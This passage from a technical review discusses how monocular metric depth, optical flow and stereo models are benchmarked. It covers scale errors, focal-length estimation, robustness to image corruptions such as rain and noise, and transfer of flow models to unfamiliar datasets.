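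The raw predictions don't even determine relative distances. With the shift of −0.1, the farthest point is five times as far as the nearest, but with a shift of 0 it would be three times as far. If the testers fitted only a scale, the best scale would be 0.157, which gives an AbsRel of 0.16 and leaves one of the three pixels outside the δ1 limit. "Aligned" scores are therefore comparable only if the testers aligned the predictions the same way.

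### From relative depth back to metres

Depth Anything, released in 2024, reduced the need for measured depths by training one model on labelled images, using it to label a huge number of ordinary photographs, and training a second model on the results. Depth Anything V2 trained the first model on computer-generated images, which have exact labels even around thin objects. The real photographs helped the second model handle images that don't look rendered. Both versions predict relative depth, although V2 also has metric variants, with separate weights for indoor and outdoor scenes.

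Other developers built models that predict metres in any scene, and these use the focal length in different ways.

- Metric3D-v2 and DA3METRIC, the metric branch of Depth Anything 3, predict depth for a standard camera and then correct for the real one. In Metric3D-v2, depth is the network's output times f/1000, so an output of 20 means 14 metres if f is 700.
- Depth Pro makes a similar correction to inverse depth, and can estimate the focal length from the image.
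- UniDepthV2 and UniK3D give the network the direction of the line of sight through each pixel, which they can also estimate.
- MoGe-2 predicts a 3D point for each pixel, then calculates which focal length would project those points onto their pixels. A separate part of the network predicts the overall scale.

With the correction in Metric3D-v2 or Depth Pro, overestimating the focal length by 30% makes every depth 30% too large. A focal length error of more than 25% puts every pixel outside the δ1 limit, even if the network is otherwise perfect. According to *Depth Pro 2*, Depth Pro estimates the focal length to within 25% for 71.7% of photographs, averaged over six datasets, compared with 88.6% for its successor.

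### Shape is mostly right, scale often isn't

*Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* reports an aligned δ1 of 99.7% for the metric model FoundationGeo on HAMMER, a dataset of close-up tabletops. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports a metric δ1 of 69.6% for the model on the same dataset, the best in that paper's comparison.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, measured this gap for 11 metric models on 4,406 real images from seven datasets. Besides KITTI, NYU and HAMMER, they used iBims-1 (indoor scenes), ETH3D and DIODE (laser scans indoors and outdoors) and DDAD (driving scenes from several cameras). For the aligned score, they multiplied each prediction by one number, the median ratio of true to predicted depth, without fitting a shift. They counted an image as failed if its metric δ1 was below 50%. The table shows averages over the seven datasets for some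 of the models, in percent.

| Model | Metric δ1, estimated focal length | Metric δ1, true focal length | Aligned δ1, true focal length | Failed images, true focal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2 | 76.9 | 87.7 | 95.8 | 8.1 |
| MoGe-3 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 95.4 | 7.7 |
| UniK3D | 81.8 | 87.4 | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| DA3METRIC | – | 86.5 | 96.2 | 9.0 |
| UniDepthV2 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 97.3 | 14.4 |
| Metric3D-v2 | – | 73.9 | 97.8 | 23.1 |
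| Depth Pro | 54.3 | 66.1 | 95.0 | 31.4 |

Metric3D-v2 has the highest aligned score of all 11 models but the third-lowest metric score. This gap comes largely from DIODE, where the model places almost everything about 1.5 times too far away. Its aligned δ1 there is 98.4%, but its metric δ1 is 2.0%. One correction factor for the whole dataset would fix most of this error. MoGe-2 fails on 19.1% of DIODE images, and a single factor would not help because it has almost no average bias; its scale is too large on some images and too small on others.

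Across all models and settings, 78.8% of the failed predictions had nearly the right shape, with an aligned δ1 of at least 90%. Correcting the scale eliminated 98.3% of the failures. Jiang and colleagues calculated each correction from the true depths of the whole image, so a user who corrects the scale from one tape measurement should expect to eliminate somewhat fewer.

Aligned scores can also be low. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* reports an aligned δ1 for MoGe-2 of 72.6% on Sintel and 66.9% on Spring, both animated films. The older MoGe reaches 86.4% on Spring, so a newer version doesn't always transfer better.

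### Newer metric results

Depth Pro 2 does much better than the original Depth Pro in tests by its developers at Apple. The table shows metric δ1 from those tests in percent, first with the true focal length and then with an estimated one.

| Model | KITTI | HAMMER | iBims-1 | DIODE | ETH3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro 2 | 98.2 / 87.9 | 89.4 / 86.3 | 94.4 / 86.6 | 74.2 / 69.2 | 97.8 / 91.8 |
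| UniK3D | 98.0 / 97.0 | 58.1 / 61.1 | 95.3 / 94.4 | 72.2 / 67.6 | 92.0 / 84.9 |
| UniDepthV2 | 97.4 / 97.6 | 48.0 / 41.3 | 94.5 / 94.6 | 62.6 / 54.3 | 87.5 / 73.9 |
| MoGe-2 | 91.5 / 42.7 | 75.3 / 66.9 | 89.0 / 77.8 | 67.2 / 51.3 | 92.1 / 90.9 |
| Depth Pro | 84.8 / 82.7 | 71.7 / 55.2 | 88.1 / 82.9 | 45.4 / 40.6 | 46.3 / 41.0 |

HAMMER was one of the two hardest datasets for the 11 models that Jiang and colleagues tested. Depth Pro 2's 89.4% on HAMMER is therefore a large improvement, if independent tests confirm it. DIODE remains difficult for every model.

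On KITTI, Depth Pro 2's δ1 on single images is about 10 points lower when the model estimates the focal length than when it is given the true one. When it processes clips of up to 50 frames and uses the median estimate for each clip, δ1 rises to 97.2%. With the true focal length, it scores almost the same on single images (98.2%) and clips (98.1%), so the gain on clips probably comes from steadier focal-length estimates rather than better depth maps.

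### Changing one thing at a time

Two datasets differ in so many ways that comparing a model's results on them can't show which difference caused an error. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) avoids this problem with a benchmark called PDE, which uses programs to generate 38 scenes, each containing a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. The programs then make 12 kinds of change to the scenes, such as moving a lamp or swapping wood for metal. The researchers tested nine models on the resulting 13,693 versions.

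They measured the average error μ and also how much the error varied. With x₀ as the prediction for the original scene, x₁ to x_N as the predictions for its changed versions, x̂ᵢ as the true depths and Δ as the error between two depth maps, the instability σ and self-inconsistency κ are

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\big(\Delta(x_i, \hat{x}_i) - \mu\big)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta(x_i, x_0)^2$$

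A model that makes equally large but different mistakes in every version has a σ of 0 and a high κ. The table shows averages over the nine models. Lower values are better, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Change | Average error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the camera around its line of sight (roll) | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Hiding part of the object behind bars | 1.97 | 0.35 |
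| Zooming in or out while moving the camera to keep the object's size | 1.94 | 0.55 |
| Rotating the object | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| Changing the lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| Changing all materials | 1.71 | 0.37 |

Lighting had little effect, even with strong shadows. Changing the focal length caused about three times as much instability as changing the lighting, although the object stayed the same size in the picture. One desk, for example, warped in Depth Pro's prediction. Depth Pro had the lowest average error of the nine models, but UniDepthV2 was slightly more stable. Depth Anything V2 had 25% lower error and 28% lower instability than a later version of MiDaS.

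These scores measure the object's shape but not its distance, because each prediction was aligned using only the object's pixels. A model could therefore place the whole desk behind the wall without getting a worse score.

HAMMER offers a similar test of scale in real rooms. A robot arm moved a camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. In 371 matched pairs of images, Jiang and colleagues found an average failure rate of 49% for the empty table and 30% with objects on it. The scale error was lower with objects for 10 of the 11 models. It fell by almost as much when they calculated it from the background alone, so the objects helped the models judge the scale of the whole room. The pairs come from only six scenes, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

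MA-DepthMap, one of two models from *MetricAnything*, was the exception. It tends to underestimate distances, and adding objects shrank its estimates further. It succeeded on 154 of the 165 HAMMER images that at least nine models failed, probably because its usual underestimation offset the other models' error.

More visual detail doesn't always improve scale estimates. In recordings of boards with and without printed posters, all 11 models had a larger average scale error on the boards with posters, which they typically placed at about half their true distance. A poster can be any size, so its text and pictures are poor evidence of distance. The recordings also differed in camera path, so the posters may not have caused the larger error.

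### Far from the training data

Most metric models learn from images of rooms and streets, where depths range from about a metre to a hundred metres. In SCARED, which contains images from inside the body, depths range from 15 to 246 millimetres. In AerialMetric, drones take the images from a height of 80 or 120 metres. Jiang and colleagues left both datasets out because failures on them could simply reflect unfamiliar images. An aligned score would be especially misleading in surgery. If a model predicted a depth of 3 metres for tissue that was 60 millimetres away, but got the shape right, it would be wrong by a factor of 50 and still score perfectly.

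Depth models can fail at distances near the edge of their training range, as they do on HAMMER's close-up images of tabletops. DepthVLM, a metric depth model built on a vision-language model, was trained on room scans and driving scenes. It failed on 11% of HAMMER images with a median depth above 1 metre and on all images with a median depth below 0.6 metres. Training on close-up data doesn't reliably prevent these failures. UniDepthV2 and UniK3D were trained on some close-up data and failed on 53% and 43% of HAMMER's images, whereas MoGe-2 was trained on no close-up tabletop dataset and failed on 24%.

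Trees cause a different kind of error. All 11 models failed on three outdoor DIODE images that show bare trees in front of buildings. MoGe-2 outlined both the trees and the buildings accurately but put the buildings too close to the trees. In one image, the far parts of the scene are 37.5 times as distant as the near parts, but MoGe-2 predicted 11.8 times. Trees vary in size, so how large they appear gives little indication of their distance. Models could make the same error in forests, although three images of trees near buildings are weak evidence for that.

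Glass makes depth hard to estimate because it shows whatever is behind it. On Booster, an indoor dataset with many transparent and mirror-like surfaces, UniK3D scores 73.5% on metric δ1 and Depth Pro 2 scores 65.7%, both with the true focal length. On iBims-1, they score 95.3% and 94.4%. The scores cover whole images, so other differences between the two datasets may account for part of the drop.

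Specialising a model for unusual scenes can make it worse on ordinary ones. WildMoGe is a version of MoGe-2 adapted to distant landmarks. With the true focal length, its metric δ1 on the seven everyday datasets is 84.9%, compared with 87.4% for MoGe-2.

### Why published scores disagree

Two careful tests of the same model on the same dataset can give very different results. With an estimated focal length, Depth Pro's metric δ1 on KITTI is 38.3% in Jiang and colleagues' test and 82.7% in *Depth Pro 2*. With the true focal length, the scores are 88.8% and 84.8%, so most of the disagreement comes from the estimate. Jiang and colleagues reproject every image before running the model on it, and this difference in preparation may affect how well the model can estimate the focal length.

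Developers' own figures also need checking. The MoGe-3 paper lists a δ1 of 85.1% on KITTI when the model isn't given the true focal length, but Jiang and colleagues measured 55.3% with the public weights. The developers confirmed the discrepancy and recommended using the reproducible result.

The ground truth also has errors and gaps. Depth Pro 2 leaves out every dataset recorded with a Kinect, including NYU, on the grounds that Kinect depths are noisy, biased and incomplete. In the hardest outdoor images in DIODE, the laser scans cover only 4% to 30% of the pixels.

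A few bad laser points can make a good prediction score very badly. In one DDAD image, some false readings appear very close to the camera. Aligning MoGe-2's prediction by the median ratio gives a δ1 of 66% on this image. A common alternative is to choose the scale that minimises the average relative error on a small grid, but the false points pull that scale far too low and δ1 drops to 2%.

Training data can also overlap with the test data. Five of Jiang and colleagues' 11 models had trained on DDAD, so their scores there aren't zero-shot. *MetricAnything* excludes results where the model is known to have trained on the test dataset. But such checks depend on what developers disclose, and they usually cover only the depth datasets. Ten of Jiang and colleagues' 11 models start from DINOv2 or DINOv3, and a list of depth datasets doesn't show which unlabelled photographs were used to train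 those networks.

Some ground truth comes partly from a model that researchers might want to test. MetricScenes, a collection of landmark scenes, uses MoGe-2 to help fill gaps in its depth maps and to set the scale of the foreground. Testing MoGe-2 on those pixels would partly compare the model with its own output.

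## What do corruptions do to optical flow and stereo?

Optical flow and stereo models compare two images, whereas monocular depth models use only one. Corruption mostly harms flow and stereo models by making a point in one image look like the wrong point in the other.

### How a match goes wrong

A simple matching method takes a small patch of the first image I₁, tries it at many displacements u in the second image I₂, and adds up the squared differences in brightness:

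$$S(u) = \sum_{x \in patch} \big(I_1(x) - I_2(x + u)\big)^2$$

The method chooses the displacement with the lowest sum. Neural networks compare learned features rather than raw brightness, but they also depend on the true position matching better than the wrong ones.

A patch of asphalt 7 pixels square might have a brightness standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In clean images, the sum of squared differences is 0 at the true position and about 0.04 (49 × 2 × 0.02²) at a different piece of asphalt. The Gaussian noise in RobustSpring has a standard deviation of 0.115 and differs between the two images. It raises both sums by about 1.3 on average, and each sum also varies randomly by about 0.26. Because this variation is much larger than the 0.04 margin, any one wrong position has a lower sum than the true one about 45% of the time. With hundreds of wrong positions available,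 the method will almost always pick one of them. Foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a margin of about 3.9, which is large enough for the method to match it correctly despite the noise.

Rain and snow cause a different problem because they move. Where a match is unclear, a flow network usually estimates the motion from the surroundings, which works well on a plain wall but badly among falling drops. Suppose a streak of rain 3 pixels wide moves 60 pixels between frames in front of a parked car. If the network assigns this motion to a strip 30 pixels wide, nine tenths of the pixels with the wrong motion show only the car.

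Oei and colleagues found that this kind of spreading causes most of the harm, since excluding the rain pixels barely changed the scores. They also report that the false motion stays close to the drops and flakes in accurate models but spreads over the background in less accurate ones.

### Nine flow models in bad conditions

RobustSpring (ICLR 2026) covers nine optical flow models, two scene flow models and six stereo models. The table shows the flow models' EPE-based stability scores, which measure how many pixels a corruption moves the predicted vectors on average.

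| Model | Brightness | Defocus | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Frost | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 4.02 | 7.60 | 16.73 | 8.54 |
| GMFlow | 0.33 | 0.53 | 4.70 | 3.32 | 8.20 | 8.60 | 3.60 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.33 | 0.51 | 5.70 | 2.09 | 7.38 | 19.99 | 4.69 |
| FlowFormer | 0.68 | 0.55 | 6.56 | 2.89 | 8.18 | 11.13 | 7.92 |
| GMA | 0.36 | 0.56 | 2.81 | 1.92 | 8.13 | 33.00 | 5.30 |
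| SPyNet | 2.72 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 2.95 | 6.97 | 18.20 | 12.08 |
| RAFT | 0.92 | 1.03 | 7.43 | 3.19 | 8.37 | 42.41 | 7.16 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 2.56 | 7.22 | 63.71 | 39.79 |
| PWC-Net | 1.04 | 0.98 | 2.79 | 2.88 | 8.27 | 40.18 | 39.73 |

Brightness and defocus mostly move the flow predictions by a pixel or less, while rain moves them by 9 to 64 pixels. No model does well under every corruption. FlowNet2 has the best score under Gaussian noise but the worst in rain, and SEA-RAFT, the most stable model overall, has the worst score under JPEG compression.

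Rain changes SEA-RAFT's flow predictions by more than a pixel over 37% of the image, and RAFT's over 39%. The vectors that change move by roughly 45 pixels in SEA-RAFT and 109 in RAFT. In GMFlow, 64% of the vectors change, but by only about 13 pixels each.

Frost affects all nine models almost equally, with scores from 6.97 to 8.37, probably because they match the motionless frost instead of the scene. The score would then depend mainly on how fast the scene moves.

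Oei and colleagues suggest architectural reasons why some models handle noise better than others. GMFlow and FlowFormer, which use transformers, do badly under noise, and this may be because they compare each point with the whole other image. SEA-RAFT and FlowNet2 resist noise, perhaps because they refine their estimates in several stages.

The scores fit these hypotheses only partly. RAFT also refines its estimate repeatedly, yet it has the worst average over the four kinds of noise, at 6.8 pixels compared with 6.3 for FlowFormer and 1.6 for SEA-RAFT. The models also differ in age and training data, so comparing nine finished models can't isolate the effect of one design choice.

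SEA-RAFT's lead also calls for caution because the tested checkpoint may have been trained on Spring's public frames, which would have given it an advantage that the other eight models lacked. Oei and colleagues state that they used no model fine-tuned on Spring, but they list SEA-RAFT's checkpoint as "Spring (M)".

### Does a second camera help?

Scene flow models estimate 3D motion from two stereo pairs, so they could in principle use the second camera to correct bad matches. In RobustSpring, the second camera brought no clear benefit. The mean stability score for optical flow is 3.39 for M-FUSE and 5.03 for RAFT-3D, both within the range of the ordinary flow models. Rain changes M-FUSE's flow by 10.21 pixels and RAFT-3D's by 27.89.

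Both models also predict the disparity of each point in the second frame. Corruption moves 2.9% of RAFT-3D's values by more than a pixel, compared with 4.2% of M-FUSE's. RAFT-3D's greater stability is of little use, though, because 57% of its values are already off by more than a pixel on clean images, compared with 33% of M-FUSE's.

The six stereo models come from four networks. Oei and colleagues tested all four with weights trained on Scene Flow, a rendered dataset that includes FlyingThings3D, and tested LEAStereo and GANet again with weights trained on KITTI. For the Scene Flow versions, the table gives the mean change in disparity in pixels, with the mean error on clean images for comparison.

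| Model | Clean error | Brightness | Defocus | Impulse noise | Rain | Snow | Mean of 20 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | 3.02 | 2.13 | 2.47 | 21.16 | 79.42 | 51.30 | 16.57 |
| ACVNet | 1.52 | 6.89 | 1.10 | 53.14 | 12.92 | 18.62 | 15.79 |
| LEAStereo | 3.88 | 1.27 | 2.02 | 85.24 | 22.14 | 20.51 | 21.90 |
| GANet | 4.59 | 2.11 | 2.46 | 38.94 | 26.50 | 17.24 | 12.11 |

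Noise does far more damage in stereo than in optical flow, where impulse noise moves predictions by at most 7.4 pixels. The wide search for matches in stereo may be part of the reason. For example, the stereo network of Mayer and colleagues searches 160 pixels along a row, and a random match in that range would usually be tens of pixels off.

RAFT-Stereo handles noise best and rain worst. GANet has the largest clean error of the four networks but the smallest average change.

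Zoom blur changes between 59.5% and 74.9% of the disparities by more than a pixel, depending on the model, but some of this change isn't model error. The blurred image is an average of copies magnified by up to about 1.24 times, with a mean of 1.11. Magnifying both views also magnifies the disparity, so a disparity of 50 pixels becomes about 55. Even a perfect matcher's estimates would therefore change by more than a pixel wherever the disparity is above about 9 pixels.

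The two retested networks fail differently after training on KITTI. Gaussian noise shifts the original LEAStereo's disparities by 80.89 pixels on average. The KITTI version's scores on the 20 corruptions have a median of 7.55 and a standard deviation of 5.15, so none can be close to 80. KITTI's photographs contain some real camera noise, which may have helped.

But the KITTI versions make small errors more often. After training on KITTI's real street scenes, defocus blur changes 29% of LEAStereo's disparities by more than a pixel, compared with 9% for the original version. For GANet, the figures are 41% and 12%. Both KITTI versions are also less accurate on clean Spring images.

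### Corrupting real video

RobustSpring's scenes are computer-generated. Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) corrupted real footage in *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, though most of their corruptions are synthetic. They tested 33 variants of 17 flow methods on 24 corruptions at five severities. Seven of the corruptions affect the two frames differently, for example by overexposing only one of them or damaging the video stream.

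They built two test sets. KITTI-FC has 80 image pairs from KITTI with 20 of the corruptions. GoPro-FC uses all 24 on five handheld video sequences, sampled at 30 or 10 frames per second. GoPro-FC has no true flow, so it can only measure stability. On KITTI-FC, they also calculated how much the error grows:

$$R^d = EPE_{corrupted} - EPE_{clean}$$

Both errors are distances from the true flow, so unlike the stability score, R^d can be negative when a corruption happens to help.

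The visible change in a corrupted image is a poor predictor of how much harm the corruption does. The table compares four corruptions on RAFT, whose error on clean images is 4.29 pixels when it hasn't trained on KITTI. A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means the pixel values are closer to those of the original image.

| Corruption | PSNR | Error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 25.8 | 10.3 | 6.0 |
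| Spatter | 24.8 | 21.5 | 17.2 |
| Colour saturation | 19.3 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Fog | 11.7 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

Fog changes the pixel values most but leaves edges and texture in place, while JPEG compression removes the fine detail needed for matching. Yi and colleagues also found that JPEG compression and spatter did more harm than saturation at nearly equal image quality. Their simulated fog does not vary with distance, so their fog results are weak evidence about real fog.

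Flow models tolerate some differences between the two frames well. Underexposing one frame, down to a quarter of its brightness at the highest severity, moved RAFT's predictions by only 0.43 pixels on average. Overexposing a frame moved them by 3.30 pixels. Yi and colleagues explain that overexposure destroys detail in bright areas by turning them pure white, while underexposure preserves more detail.

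On KITTI-FC, frost changed the predictions most for all 14 supervised models that hadn't trained on KITTI, and spatter came second for 13 of them. On GoPro-FC, RAFT's stability score under frost was 11.0 at 30 frames per second and 32.0 at 10, when everything moves about three times as far between frames. A model that predicts no motion behind the frost would show this pattern, but this isn't proof, because some other scores, including Gaussian noise's, rose by similar factors.

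Video compression also changes optical flow predictions. One H.264 setting moved RAFT's predictions by an average of 2.6 pixels across the five severities at 30 frames per second, compared with 1.4 pixels for Gaussian noise.

A few corruptions slightly reduced the error. Mild pixelation, for instance, lowered GMA's error by 0.06 pixels. Yi and colleagues suggest that pixelation removes misleading texture, but with 80 image pairs such a small gain could easily be chance.

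### Better on clean streets, worse in snow

Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned the supervised models on 120 clean KITTI pairs and retested them. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024), lists the results. Each cell gives the end-point error against the true flow before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Clean | Snow | Mean of 20 corruptions |
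|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 4.29 → 1.81 | 14.01 → 35.76 | 9.54 → 8.51 |
| GMA | 4.19 → 2.43 | 14.15 → 51.76 | 9.97 → 10.64 |
| SKFlow | 3.97 → 2.78 | 13.65 → 39.65 | 9.29 → 9.65 |
| CSFlow | 4.11 → 1.96 | 13.98 → 17.32 | 8.88 → 6.27 |
| SAMFlow-H | 3.78 → 1.45 | 10.73 → 10.56 | 8.39 → 4.71 |

All five models improved greatly on clean KITTI images, but GMA and SKFlow got worse on corrupted ones, mainly because of snow. SAMFlow-H, which uses features from Segment Anything, improved on both, although its error in snow hardly changed.

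The earlier version recommends unsupervised models, which learn from video without flow labels, because corruption increases their error proportionally less. ARFlow's error roughly doubles, from 3.02 pixels on clean images to 5.76 on corrupted ones, while the fine-tuned SAMFlow-H's error more than triples. SAMFlow-H is still more accurate on corrupted images. ARFlow was also trained on KITTI's raw video rather than on 120 labelled pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

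### Are accurate flow models more robust?

The benchmarks seem to disagree on whether more accurate methods are more robust. In *FlowBench*, Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) concluded that methods with the best scores on standard benchmarks lack reliability and the ability to generalize. Oei and colleagues found that accurate models tend to be more robust, though the trend was weak. Yi and colleagues first wrote that robustness depends heavily on clean accuracy, but revised this to say that accuracy is associated with robustness and doesn't determine it.

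The three studies tested rather different things.

| | FlowBench | RobustSpring | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow models | 57 checkpoints | 9 models | 33 variants of 17 methods |
| Images | three datasets | one animated film | real driving and handheld video |
| Disturbances | 23 corruptions, 9 adversarial attacks | 20 corruptions | 24 corruptions |
| Severity | level 3 of 5 | one level | average of five levels |

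Agnihotri and colleagues say that the best models are unreliable, and Oei and colleagues say that less accurate models tend to be even less stable. These claims conflict less than they seem to. SEA-RAFT is the most accurate and most stable of RobustSpring's nine models, yet rain moves its predictions by 16.73 pixels, about 46 times its clean error of 0.36.

Adversarial attacks may also have made FlowBench's verdict more negative. Oei and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness in optical flow. They suggest that accurate models attend to fine details, which an attacker can exploit.

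The relation between accuracy and robustness also depends on the choice of corruptions. Across RobustSpring's nine models, clean error and the mean stability score have a rank correlation of 0.78, but an ordinary correlation of only 0.31. Weather effects contribute two thirds of the total score, and the rank correlation for them alone is 0.53. For the four kinds of noise it is −0.12, so the more accurate models have no advantage on noise. A benchmark with more noise and fewer weather effects could easily show no relation between accuracy and robustness.

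RobustSpring scores stability rather than accuracy, but Yi and colleagues' results make this a less likely explanation. They ranked 14 supervised models that hadn't been trained on KITTI by both stability and increase in error, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.83. Error on clean images has a rank correlation of about 0.64 with each measure. Some models still change rank a lot, such as DPFlow, which is ninth by stability and third by increase in error.

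Dividing by clean error matters much more. Among RobustSpring's nine models, SEA-RAFT has the highest ratio of mean stability score to clean error, at 8.2, and SPyNet has the lowest, at about 1. Using this ratio to measure robustness changes the rank correlation between clean error and robustness from 0.78 to −0.80, so accurate models look much less robust. Some of that reversal is arithmetic, because a small clean error inflates the ratio. Absolute errors are therefore a better basis for choosing a flow model for bad weather, and the ratio is useful only for showing how misleading clean tests would be.

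A model's stability ranking may not carry over between benchmarks either. Four models appear in both RobustSpring and KITTI-FC. From most to least stable on average, the order is SEA-RAFT, FlowFormer, GMA, RAFT in RobustSpring, and RAFT, GMA, SEA-RAFT, FlowFormer in KITTI-FC without fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues used the same later training data for all their supervised models, and SEA-RAFT ranked only tenth of 14 for stability despite having one of the lowest clean errors. Its first place in RobustSpring may therefore be due as much to its checkpoint as to its design.

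## Does optical flow transfer to new datasets?

Optical flow models train on one dataset after another, and each stage produces a checkpoint with different strengths. Most of the training images are synthetic because labelling real motion is slow. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* that tracking a few dozen points by hand through a few seconds of video takes several hours.

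Optical flow models are usually trained in four stages. The first uses FlyingChairs, which contains rendered chairs sliding over random photographs, and the second uses FlyingThings3D, which adds motion in depth. The third, the Sintel stage, mixes FlyingThings3D with Sintel, KITTI and HD1K, a dataset of real driving scenes. The last stage continues training on KITTI alone.

The table shows how these stages change RAFT's WAUC scores in tests by Bauer and colleagues. Scores are percentages, and higher is better. Driving and VIPER consist of rendered street scenes. RAFT was not trained on Driving, VIPER or Spring.

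| Last training stage | FlyingThings3D | Sintel | KITTI | Driving | VIPER | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingChairs | 64.1 | 71.5 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 48.6 | 88.2 |
| FlyingThings3D | 78.8 | 82.5 | 63.3 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 93.3 |
| Sintel | 77.9 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 94.0 |
| KITTI | 57.7 | 73.0 | 85.5 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 87.0 |

Each of the first three stages improves RAFT on all three unfamiliar datasets. Fine-tuning on KITTI then undoes some of this improvement. It raises RAFT's end-point error on Spring from 0.61 to 3.36 pixels, and all 13 models with checkpoints from before and after this fine-tuning lose accuracy on Spring.

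All 13 models lose accuracy on Driving too, even though, like KITTI, it shows streets from a car. Average end-point error still fell for 7 of them, so some models made fewer very large errors while becoming less precise. KITTI's 200 labelled training scenes may be too few for a model to retain what it learned earlier.

Published benchmark results usually come from models fine-tuned on the same benchmark's training images, so they are weak evidence of transfer. RPKNet, a very small network, ranks third of the 13 models on KITTI after the FlyingThings3D stage, but twelfth after fine-tuning on KITTI. Across all 13 models, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.35. These tests use KITTI's training scenes, so the later ranking partly reflects how closely each model fits images it has already seen.

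### One checkpoint for every benchmark

The Robust Vision Challenge requires entrants to use the same checkpoint and settings on every benchmark, which rules out the common practice of tuning settings for each one. RAFT, for example, ran 32 refinement steps on Sintel and 24 on KITTI.

However, entrants may train on the benchmarks' own training images. *High-Resolution Multi-Scale RAFT (Robust Vision Challenge 2022)* (Jahedi, Luz and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning model, MS-RAFT+. The model's final training mix was 30% Sintel, 30% VIPER, 28% KITTI, 10% FlyingThings3D and 2% HD1K. The challenge tested flow models on Sintel, VIPER, KITTI and Middlebury, so only Middlebury, a small dataset of mostly laboratory scenes, was missing from the mix.

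MS-RAFT+ came second on Middlebury, which is decent evidence of transfer. The test wasn't purely zero-shot, though, because Jahedi and colleagues had used Middlebury images to help choose the training mix and the number of refinement steps.

The challenge also ranks models by accuracy alone, so a model can win by being accurate on every dataset without transferring unusually well. A version of GMFlow came third overall and first on Sintel, but the related GMFlow+ models did worst in the study by Bauer and colleagues, which corrects for accuracy.

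### Twenty models on six unfamiliar datasets

Bauer and colleagues tested 20 variants of 13 architectures, using checkpoints from the FlyingThings3D stage. They used held-out FlyingThings3D images as in-distribution data. The six shifted datasets were two animated films (Sintel and Spring), two sets of real street scenes (KITTI and HD1K) and two of rendered street scenes (Driving and VIPER).

A model's accuracy on FlyingThings3D predicts its accuracy on most of the other datasets very well. The correlation is 0.99 for Sintel, 0.98 for KITTI and Driving, 0.93 for HD1K, 0.82 for VIPER and 0.67 for Spring. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy lies above or below this trend.

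RAFT and GMFlow+ illustrate the difference between accuracy and effective robustness. On FlyingThings3D, RAFT scores 78.8% and GMFlow+ 84.2%. For KITTI, the fitted line is

$$\beta(x) = expit\big(0.741 \cdot logit(x) - 0.507\big)$$

which predicts 61.4% for RAFT and 67.6% for GMFlow+. RAFT actually scores 63.3%, about 1.8 points above its prediction, and GMFlow+ scores 66.3%, about 1.3 points below. GMFlow+ is therefore less robust in this sense but still the more accurate of the two on KITTI.

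The gap looks much larger in the single images that Bauer and colleagues chose as examples. RAFT is 5.8 points more accurate on their KITTI image than on their FlyingThings3D image, while GMFlow+ is 18.2 points less accurate. Over the full datasets, GMFlow+ does better than RAFT on four of the six and worse on VIPER and Spring.

The table lists all 20 variants. The third column is the plain average of the six WAUC scores on the shifted datasets, and the last is effective robustness averaged over the same six.

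| Model (year) | FlyingThings3D | Six shifted datasets | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 (2017) | 69.1 | 69.2 | +2.66 |
| IRR-PWC (2019) | 71.5 | 70.7 | +2.59 |
| SKFlow (2022) | 80.1 | 75.8 | +1.76 |
| RAFT (2020) | 78.8 | 74.8 | +1.69 |
| RPKNet (2024) | 81.7 | 76.9 | +1.59 |
| FlowNet2S (2017) | 38.7 | 49.2 | +1.33 |
| MatchFlow (R) (2023) | 81.3 | 76.1 | +1.16 |
| GMA (2021) | 78.4 | 73.8 | +0.96 |
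| MS-RAFT+ (2023) | 86.2 | 79.8 | +0.78 |
| MatchFlow (G) (2023) | 82.1 | 76.1 | +0.49 |
| CCMR+ (2024) | 86.8 | 79.9 | +0.40 |
| MemFlow (2024) | 83.5 | 76.9 | +0.15 |
| FlowFormer (2022) | 82.0 | 75.5 | −0.04 |
| FlowNet2C (2017) | 45.3 | 51.7 | −0.22 |
| SEA-RAFT (S) (2024) | 84.3 | 77.0 | −0.33 |
| SEA-RAFT (M) (2024) | 85.4 | 77.6 | −0.68 |
| SEA-RAFT (L) (2024) | 85.7 | 77.5 | −1.04 |
| GMFlow+ (2023) | 84.2 | 74.7 | −2.59 |
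| GMFlow+ (s2) (2023) | 76.6 | 68.5 | −3.09 |
| GMFlow+ (s1) (2023) | 69.9 | 56.5 | −10.55 |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that generalization has declined in recent years. Effective robustness has indeed fallen, and GMFlow+ is only part of the reason. Without the three GMFlow+ variants, the average is 1.6 points for models from 2017 to 2019, 1.1 for 2020 to 2022, 0.8 for 2023 and 0.0 for 2024.

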